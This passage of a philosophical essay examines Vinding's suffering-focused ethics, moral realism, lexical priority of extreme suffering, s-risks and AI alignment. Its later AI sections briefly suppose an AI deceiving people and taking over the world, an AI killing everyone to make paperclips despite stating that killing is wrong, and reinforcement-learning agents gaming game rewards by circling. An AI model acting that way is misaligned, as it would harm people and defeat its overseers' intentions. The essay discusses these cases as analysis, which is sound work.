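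Vinding's more important objection was to Gloor's separation of reality from interpretation. Gloor had written that when he suffers, his brain disvalues the state it is in, in the sense of wanting to end or change it. He distinguished this from a state of the world that is objectively to be disvalued. Vinding saw a kind of dualism in this, between a brain that judges and a state that it judges. He thinks there is only the state of the brain, and that the disvaluing is part of it. Since brains are part of reality, so is the disvaluing. He concluded that such a state is bad "according to that state itself", wherever in the universe it occurs.

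Gloor can accept that the disvaluing is real. A football fan's hatred of a rival club is also part of the state of his brain, but it doesn't make the club objectively hateful. Vinding could reply that the fan can be wrong because his hatred is directed at something outside him, whereas suffering is directed at itself. That difference is relevant, but "according to that state itself" works rather like the relativist's "according to moral code M1". A bystander can agree that someone's agony is bad according to the agony and still ask why that gives him a reason to do anything. At this point Vinding referred Gloor back to his argument about personal identity, so his claim that a disvalued state gives everyone a reason depends mostly on that argument.

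They also disagreed about where explanations may stop. The philosopher David Chalmers calls a concept "bedrock" if nobody can explain it in more basic terms, and many realists think moral concepts are like this. Gloor is suspicious of such concepts. Vinding asked what the alternative to them was, other than an infinite regress or a circle, and suggested that Gloor's own notion of a goal might be just as irreducible. Gloor answered that his justifications end with his fundamental intuitions, meaning what feels most right to him.

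Vinding and Gloor both eventually rely on something they don't justify further. Vinding is right that this can't be an objection to realism in particular, but he claims more for what he relies on. Gloor's intuitions guide only Gloor and people who share them. If Vinding is right about suffering, everyone who sees no reason to prevent it in others is mistaken, including people who have thought about it carefully. His claim therefore needs more support than Gloor's.

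### What introspection can show

Gloor returned to this kind of realism in the seventh post of his sequence. He took his examples from Sharon Hewitt and the philosopher Neil Sinhababu rather than from Vinding, but Vinding shares their view that people can find value in their own experiences by paying attention to them.

Hewitt distinguishes valuing, which is an activity or disposition of people, from objective value, which is a property of things. Gloor, following the philosopher R. M. Hare, doubts that objective value makes any difference. If two worlds had inhabitants with exactly the same feelings and motives, but only one contained objective value, everyone would behave identically in both. If a woman decides to pursue pleasure because she thinks it is objectively valuable, her decision comes from her psychology, whether or not she is right.

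The best reply for Vinding is to deny that there could be two such worlds. If badness is part of how agony feels, then a world with the same agony has the same badness, just as a world with water has H2O. Vinding had used the water example under Gloor's first post to answer G. E. Moore's open question argument. Moore noticed that one can always sensibly ask whether something pleasant is good, and inferred that goodness can't simply be pleasantness. Vinding pointed out that one can also sensibly ask whether water is H2O, although they are the same thing.

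This is a good answer to Moore, but it shows only that suffering and badness could be the same thing. Chemists established what water is by experiment, whereas Vinding's evidence is what suffering is like, and Gloor disagrees with him despite having suffered too.

Gloor's main objection is that "pleasure is good" can mean two things. The weaker claim, which everyone can agree with, is that pleasure is unobjectionable, other things being equal, and often something we come to want. But hedonists, who think that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, need the much stronger claim that more pleasure is always better and that anyone who doesn't value all of it is making a mistake. Gloor doesn't see how introspection could establish this, since people learn from it what pleasure feels like, not how to treat it in every part of life. He says he would prefer a short and easy life to working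 hard for millions of happy years.

He illustrates the objection with two lovers who have spent ten years looking for each other and have recently given up hope. They are a few kilometres apart, and each is about to enter an experience machine that will simulate a perfect reunion with the other. If only the quality of their experiences matters, there is no need to tell them how close they are. Gloor thinks it would still be reasonable to tell them.

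Much of this doesn't apply to Vinding. He thinks all moral value lies in consciousness, but his argument for minimizing extreme suffering doesn't depend on that, and he doesn't think we ought to maximize pleasure. A commenter under Gloor's post also argued that experience machines are much less of a problem for the claim that suffering is bad. If as many beings as possible were in machines that subjected them to prolonged, unbearable torture, the world would seem about as bad as it could be, even though all the torture took place in their experience. People who refuse a lifetime of simulated bliss because they want something real don't usually think simulated torture would be more bearable than real torture.

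But "suffering is bad" is ambiguous in the same way as "pleasure is good". It can mean that suffering is awful and that those who suffer want it to stop. It can also mean that everyone has a reason to prevent suffering, no matter whose it is, and that in extreme cases this reason outweighs all others. Introspection supports the first reading. Vinding offers further arguments for the second, so his case is stronger than a bare appeal to experience. However, someone can reject those arguments without being wrong about how suffering feels.

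Joe Carlsmith's *Against meta-ethical hedonism* addresses a family of views he has often met among realists with utilitarian sympathies. He thinks the best view of this general kind is openly mysterious and gives hedonism little support.

The lack of support for hedonism is no problem for Vinding, and he can accept some mystery, since he already says that his concepts capture reality imperfectly. But finding value in experience was attractive partly because it seemed to explain how people know about value. If it is mysterious how a sufferer can be directly aware of an "ought", the old difficulty about moral knowledge remains, though it now concerns the sufferer's experience rather than an abstract realm of values.

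More radically, Gloor also suspects that experiences have no inner qualities that would stay the same if everything around them changed. On this view, someone's pain would be a different experience if her reactions, memories and motives were different. Gloor cites Gary Drescher, who suggests that people are hard-wired to avoid certain sensations and mistake this tendency for an "intrinsic undesirability" in the sensations themselves.

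Vinding had complained, under the second post, that people who deny the reality of consciousness seldom make clear what they are denying. He said we may have some freedom about which minds to call conscious, but not about whether anyone feels anything, just as we may be free to choose which sounds to call music but not whether there is any sound. This argument is persuasive against someone who denies that agony is felt at all. It is harder to dismiss Drescher's suggestion, because one can accept that agony is felt and still think Drescher has explained why it seems to contain an "ought".

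### Evolution

Drescher's suggestion is close to evolutionary debunking, a common argument against moral realism. Animals that found injury unbearable avoided it and so left more offspring, whether or not their pain was objectively bad. According to the argument, we would therefore have evolved to be convinced that pain is bad in either case, so our conviction is not evidence of an objective fact.

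Realists have several replies, some of which appear in *Debate* (2025), a post by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog that opened a large discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum about whether morality is objective. One is that a similar story could debunk the belief that a contradiction can't be true, which nobody gives up. Another is that evolution made people intelligent, and they then worked out moral truths just as they worked out that there are infinitely many prime numbers. This would explain why many people think that strangers on the other side of the world matter as much as their neighbours, a belief with no obvious survival benefit. Bentham's Bulldog also believes that God would have arranged for us to evolve true moral beliefs, but Vinding is an atheist and cannot use this reply.

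Vinding's account of suffering suggests a more direct reply to evolutionary debunking arguments. Debunking works best against beliefs about things that are separate from the believer. Evolution presumably explains why burns hurt, but that explanation doesn't make them hurt any less. If badness is part of the pain, evolution produced the badness itself and not merely a belief in it. The reply is sound if Vinding is right that badness is part of the experience, but anti-realists dispute this.

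But Vinding uses a debunking argument himself. When he told Gloor that another person's suffering gives us the same reason to act as our own, he expected our intuitions to "scream" against it, and he attributed this to a strong sense of self that evolved because it was adaptive. If an evolutionary origin casts doubt on the belief that my pain matters more than yours, it might also cast doubt on the belief that pain matters objectively. Vinding could answer that reductionism about personal identity gives him independent grounds to distrust the sense of self, and that he has no such grounds to doubt the badness of agony. This would justify treating the two beliefs differently, but it would not give anyone who doubts that agony is objectively bad a new reason to believe it.

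Bentham's Bulldog also argues that anti-realism has absurd consequences for people's own lives. In one example, a four-year-old wants a triangular cookie so much that he will accept great agony later to get it. According to Bentham's Bulldog, an anti-realist has to say that the child isn't being irrational, as long as he knows the relevant facts. Vinding likewise thinks that being unmoved by one's own future agony is a genuine mistake.

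Peter Wildeford replied in the comments that all reasons depend on goals, but that some goals, such as avoiding unnecessary suffering, are so deeply embedded in human psychology that the reasons they provide feel unconditional. This is very close to Vinding's hypothetical imperative, whose "if" is always satisfied, except that Wildeford's "if" is satisfied because of what humans happen to be like. Unlike Vinding, he therefore could not say that a mind with no such goal was making a mistake.

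Richard Y. Chappell, a philosopher who took the realist side, pressed Wildeford on whether good reasoning also depends on our goals. Chappell doesn't think our expectation that emeralds will still be green in the future is just a preference that someone else might reasonably lack. If some beliefs are justified whatever anyone wants, he finds it no more mysterious that some goals are too. Vinding could use this argument, which has the advantage of not relying on what agony feels like. But Chappell's examples of justified goals are averting misery and promoting happiness, so the argument would not help Vinding show that one matters more than the other.

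## Extreme suffering as the first priority for a future shaped by AI

Vinding's second premise is that extreme suffering has lexical priority, meaning that no amount of happiness, knowledge or anything else can outweigh it. He admits that this premise is harder to establish than the claim that suffering is bad in itself.

Vinding asks us to imagine two rooms. In one, the greatest scientists who will ever live are close to great discoveries, which will never have any practical use. In the other, a person burns alive for as long as the scientists keep working. Vinding thinks we should stop the scientists immediately, however highly we value knowledge for its own sake. He thinks preventing extreme suffering would also take priority over anything else we might put in the scientists' room.

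Most people will agree about the scientists, but they would give the same answer if they thought that burning alive was only a million times worse than losing the discoveries, which is a much weaker claim than Vinding's. To tell the two views apart, we would have to put more good in the scientists' room than anyone can picture. Vinding warns that our minds hardly register the difference between ten thousand and ten million times as much suffering, so we couldn't rely much on our intuitions about such a room.

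Vinding also appeals to the sufferer's own judgement. He says that someone in extreme suffering always finds it immensely important, whereas someone in extreme happiness may not be tempted to claim that it deserves priority over everything else. This is a real difference, but a person in agony can think of nothing else, so she is a poor judge of how it compares with other things. Some women choose to have another child after an agonising labour. Given his view of personal identity, Vinding could reply that a woman who chooses this is consenting on behalf of a later state of mind that will not consent.

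### Nearly equal pains

Vinding also ranks extreme suffering above milder suffering. He holds that one person roasting inside a brazen bull, an ancient torture device, is worse than any finite number of mild headaches. The usual objection proceeds by small steps. Suppose suffering comes in 100 levels of severity, with the headache at level 1 and the brazen bull at level 100. Ten people suffering at level 99 seems worse than one person suffering at level 100, a hundred people at level 98 seems worse again, and so on down to level 1. It follows that 10^99 headaches are worse than the brazen bull. To avoid this, Vinding apparently has to say that at some level, one person's suffering outweighs that of any number of people at the barely different level below.

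One of Vinding's replies is that pains of similar severity may have no ranking, and that only clearly different ones, such as torture and a headache, stand in a lexical order. He then doesn't have to say that one pain outweighs any number of slightly milder ones. But the step-by-step argument from torture to headaches fails only if, at some step, no number of people with the milder pain is worse than one person with the slightly more severe pain. That is hard to believe when the milder pain is nearly the worst torture and a million people are undergoing it.

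He also points out that a threshold can exist without anyone knowing exactly where it is. A natural place for it is the point at which the sufferer can no longer consent, however hard she tries. Vinding compares the ability to consent to a net that contains the badness of an experience, and the experience itself becomes far worse when the net breaks.

His best reply is that the objection assumes every step in severity is small. A spring pulls harder as we stretch it, until a little more stretching breaks it and the pull drops to zero. Similarly, a slightly hotter brazen bull might cause suffering that is enormously worse. Vinding adds that anyone who thinks suffering matters already accepts one such jump, because no number of neutral experiences adds up to anything as bad as the mildest suffering.

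There may well be sudden jumps in how bad pain feels, though Vinding supports this idea with analogies from physics and a speculative theory of brain waves rather than measurements of pain. But a jump could make suffering a thousand times worse without making it worse than any number of headaches. The comparison with neutral experiences doesn't solve this problem, because a million neutral experiences together still aren't bad, whereas even one headache that causes suffering is somewhat bad.

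Lexical priority also has awkward consequences for everyday risks. A family that drives to the beach accepts a tiny chance of burning to death in a crash. If no amount of enjoyment can outweigh extreme suffering, it is hard to see how a day at the beach could justify any risk of it. Vinding could reply that staying at home is dangerous too, and that people who never enjoy themselves are little help to others. The trip might then be acceptable, but it would be odd if its only justification were that it helps reduce extreme suffering.

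In a footnote, Vinding says that even a classical utilitarian, who rejects lexical priority, can treat his conclusion as correct for all practical purposes if she thinks extreme suffering is bad enough and there is enough of it.

### A civilization of 10^32 people

The fallback might fail in a much larger civilization. Vinding cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that the accessible universe could sustain at least 10^34 years of human life, which is 10^32 lives if each lasts a century. Vinding asks us to suppose that 99.999999 percent of these people are extremely happy and that the other one in 100 million live lives full of extreme suffering. That second group would contain 10^24 people, more than a hundred trillion times the Earth's present population. He asks whether the happiness of the rest could justify creating the people who suffer.

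For anyone who weighs suffering against happiness, the answer depends on how much more weight they give to extreme suffering. Suppose a happy life has a value of +1 and a life of extreme suffering has a value of −1,000,000. The happy lives then add up to almost 10^32 and the lives of extreme suffering to −10^30, so the civilization is overwhelmingly good. If each life of extreme suffering instead counts as −1,000,000,000, those lives add up to −10^33 and the civilization is terrible. A person who thinks extreme suffering is a million times as important as happiness would probably agree with Vinding about the scientists, but would welcome a future that he considers an atrocity.

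A view without lexical priority can also reach his verdict. Derek Parfit held that each extra life of agony is as bad as the last, and found it more plausible that extra happiness adds less and less value. If so, the total value of happiness might level off. If happiness could never make up for more than 10^20 lives of agony, for example, this civilization would contain ten thousand times that many.

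Vinding's premise implies that a galaxy of blissful people with a single victim of unbearable torture is worse than an empty galaxy. He accepts that, by the principle he defends, it would have been better if the world had never existed, and says the fault lies with the world.

### What Vinding thinks we should do

Vinding rejects violence, including destroying the world to end suffering, and puts great weight on cooperation. His main practical aim is to reduce s-risks, risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. He thinks such an outcome requires only that humanity settles space on a large scale and that the settlers care too little about suffering, as factory farming shows people can. Many unrelated chains of events could also lead to this outcome, so it may be fairly likely even if each chain is improbable.

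The scale matters because Vinding multiplies the amount of suffering by its probability. He says space could contain more than ten million times as much suffering as the Earth ever will. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of that would be as bad, in expectation, as ten thousand Earths' worth. He therefore thinks making the worst futures less likely does more good than ending suffering on Earth a century sooner.

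AI could increase or reduce these risks. Sotala and Gloor (2017) discuss suffering that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might cause or prevent. Vinding mentions that AI systems could drive humanity extinct and then create suffering themselves. He also thinks that rivalry in space would probably make an AI arms race more likely. He recommends cooperation, research on s-risks, and getting more people to care about suffering, which he thinks will be useful whichever dangers turn out to be real.

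Vinding's reasons for cooperating are mostly strategic. Some possible futures contain so much suffering that people of almost any moral outlook would want to prevent them, and an aggressive movement would alienate these potential allies. He cites the political scientist Robert Axelrod, whose simulations had players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. In the simpler games, the winning strategy was to start by cooperating and then copy the other player's last move. When Axelrod introduced random mistakes, players did better if they forgave about a tenth of the defections. Vinding even warns against dogmatic opposition to settling space, because it might dissuade only compassionate people and leave space to everyone else.

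These reasons would not apply if someone knew that violence would prevent more extreme suffering than it caused. Vinding says one may accept other moral constraints, but if minimizing extreme suffering is the most important thing about our actions, it must override a rule against violence. In practice, his view avoids this conclusion because nobody can know that violence would have this effect in the distant future.

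That uncertainty also threatens his own priorities. In *Reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* (2025), Vinding asks what would follow if we could never tell whether our actions increase or reduce suffering in the long run, though he isn't convinced that we can't. Suppose someone has 95 percent confidence in a view on which all consequences count, and 5 percent in one on which only consequences we can realistically assess count. If she can't derive any recommendation from the first view, she can follow the second. In one of his illustrations, which discounts the future, 99 percent of the value we can influence lies within the next 700 years.

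A commenter objected that different time cut-offs can support opposite actions. A donation to make slaughter more humane may reduce suffering in the short term, but if it raises the price of meat from larger animals, it may eventually increase the suffering of wild animals. Whether to donate then depends on how far ahead one looks, and the commenter saw no non-arbitrary way to decide that. Vinding replied only that his approach doesn't have to use discount rates, which doesn't solve the problem.

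In *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* (2025), Vinding gives a reason to reduce suffering that doesn't depend on forecasts. He argues that a general who can stop his soldiers from torturing people should do so even if he has no idea of the long-term effects, because a compassionate person would. Vinding's most recent book, announced in *New Book — Compassionate Purpose* (2026), is about personal development for people who want to reduce extreme suffering. He has not withdrawn his 2020 priorities, but he now gives more reasons to reduce suffering that don't depend on long-term outcomes.

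The Center for Reducing Suffering, which Vinding co-founded, is similarly cautious about AI. Its *Should Suffering-Reducers Focus on AI?* considers both the danger that AI will let harmful values dominate the future permanently and the difficulty of knowing what would help. It recommends taking AI seriously without neglecting everything else, and favours neglected research topics such as the possible suffering of artificial minds.

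### Whose values should AI follow?

People usually describe AI alignment as the problem of making powerful AI do what humans want. In his 2018 essay, Vinding argued that nobody can solve this problem precisely, even in principle, because humans don't all want the same thing. For example, no machine can satisfy both the people who think the ideal future population is zero and the many classical utilitarians who think it is very large.

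Vinding thinks even one person's preferences would be too vague for a machine to carry out. A brain contains far too little information to rank all possible states of the world, and a new argument can easily reverse a person's moral views. Our ancestors ten million years ago had no preferences about space colonization, and we likewise have none about things we can't yet conceive of. He concludes that the most we can expect is a set of rough rules that reflect a compromise.

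This is a good argument against building a machine to carry out today's wishes forever. It is less of a problem for a machine that keeps asking people what they want, because that machine doesn't need to predict what they will want in twenty years. Vinding's conclusion allows for such a machine, since he still thinks making AI safe is worthwhile.

If there are moral truths, AI could in theory aim at something better than anyone's preferences. Vinding's footnote on moral realism leaves this possibility open. But people would still need a compromise, because those who had discovered a moral truth would have to live with others who rejected it. The essay mentions that people disagree about whether any good can outweigh extreme suffering. An AI built to follow Vinding's answer would impose it on many people who reject it.

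Leighton and Veldran (2026) argue in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* that aligning powerful AI with today's flawed values could make our moral blind spots permanent. Vinding has the same reason to worry, since he thinks humanity shows a gross lack of concern for suffering.

### Could an unconscious system understand suffering?

In *Consciousness*, an excerpt from his book *Reflections on Intelligence* (2016, revised 2024), Vinding argues that an unconscious superintelligence could not work out moral truths for us. He says that making an informed judgment about whether extreme suffering has overriding importance requires knowing what suffering is like. He concludes that an unconscious system could not surpass the best humans in general wisdom. He argues that it also could not surpass them in all of science, because it would have no experiences of its own to report.

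A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Vinding had written this before GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 could already write with apparent social skill and wisdom, and hardly anyone thought it was conscious. The commenter saw no reason why a much larger system could not deceive people and take over the world without any inner experience. Another commenter replied that GPT-3 was only generalising from what conscious people had written and did not know what any experience was like.

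The objection has become much stronger as a point about ability. As of late 2026, AI systems do original mathematics and science at a level few people can match. If they are unconscious, most of what we call scientific creativity doesn't require consciousness. Nobody has a reliable test for whether they are conscious, so their abilities don't refute Vinding outright. His narrower claim survives in any case, because a system can write a moving description of agony without knowing what agony is like.

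It is less clear how much this ignorance would matter. An unconscious system could learn from people's reports that they would give up anything to end certain pains. Most philosophers depend on such reports too, since few have been tortured. In his 2020 book, Vinding describes Jo Cameron, a retired Scottish teacher who apparently can't feel pain and reports never having been anxious or depressed, yet is said to be exceptionally kind and compassionate. She seems able to care about suffering without much experience of it, though she is conscious and so is not a counterexample to Vinding's claim about machines.

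If Vinding is right that only experience can confirm how bad extreme suffering is, a machine would have to experience extreme suffering to be sure. His priorities provide a strong reason not to build such a machine.

### Would a system act on what it knew?

Even if a superintelligence knew that extreme suffering ought not to exist, it might not care. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that if humans can reconsider their goals, a superintelligence should be able to too. The philosopher Leonard Dung replies in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) that it might have no reason to change its goals. For example, a system that wants only to make paperclips would expect to make fewer if it started caring about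 morality.

Moral realism alone does not solve this problem. Häggström (2021) points out in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that a superintelligence would also have to be able to learn the moral truths, and that learning them would have to make it act on them. Moral internalists accept something close to this last claim, since they think that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is at least somewhat motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 percent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41 percent accepted or leaned towards internalism.

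Dung thinks that even internalism offers no protection, because it is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. An AI could write excellent papers on ethics, say that killing is wrong, and then kill everyone to make paperclips. An internalist would say that the AI never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but that would not prevent the deaths.

Vinding's realism does little better, because agony motivates whoever is in it to end their own agony, but not necessarily other people's. Torturers know what pain is like and still inflict it. Vinding relies on his argument about John1 and John2 to get from one's own suffering to other people's, but an intelligent egoist can follow that argument without being moved by it. An unconscious system would not even feel the urge to escape suffering of its own.

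Dung also draws on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to get as much reward as possible and developers can reward almost anything. Some systems have become very good at collecting points in video games by moving in circles instead of playing as the designers intended. He leaves open whether developers could train much broader abilities with equally arbitrary rewards.

### What doesn't depend on realism

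Vinding says that anti-realists can accept the priority of reducing suffering. Thomas Metzinger, whom he quotes in support of minimizing it, is not a realist. Anti-realists may also find two of Vinding's arguments compelling. Another chapter of the 2020 book defends the priority of extreme suffering by appealing to a choice to side with those who are worst off. Vinding also adapts an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, arguing that if we had to choose the world's moral rules without knowing which sentient being we would be born as, we would probably want protection against the worst suffering.

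Most of his practical advice requires even weaker assumptions. A classical utilitarian also has reason to prevent a future that consists almost entirely of suffering, and anyone who wants to prevent it has reason to cooperate with others who do. Vinding's doubts about AI alignment concern human disagreement and the limits of the brain, so they don't require moral truths either. An anti-realist can even accept a version of his claim about unconscious machines. She can say that a system lacks information that matters to her if it doesn't know what agony is like, without thinking that this information includes an objective "ought".

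A person could choose strict lexical priority without being a realist, and would need realism only to say that people who choose differently are wrong. If the inhabitants of the civilization of 10^32 thought carefully about the 10^24 who suffer and decided that everyone else's happiness was worth it, Vinding could say that they were mistaken about a fact. An anti-realist couldn't say this, though she could oppose them just as fiercely.

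This leaves a realist some hope that the inhabitants will eventually discover their mistake. Dung's argument is a reason not to rely on that hope, particularly if machines make the decisions, because they might know the truth and not care. Vinding and an anti-realist who shares his concern therefore have much the same reason to influence what people and machines care about before such a civilization exists.
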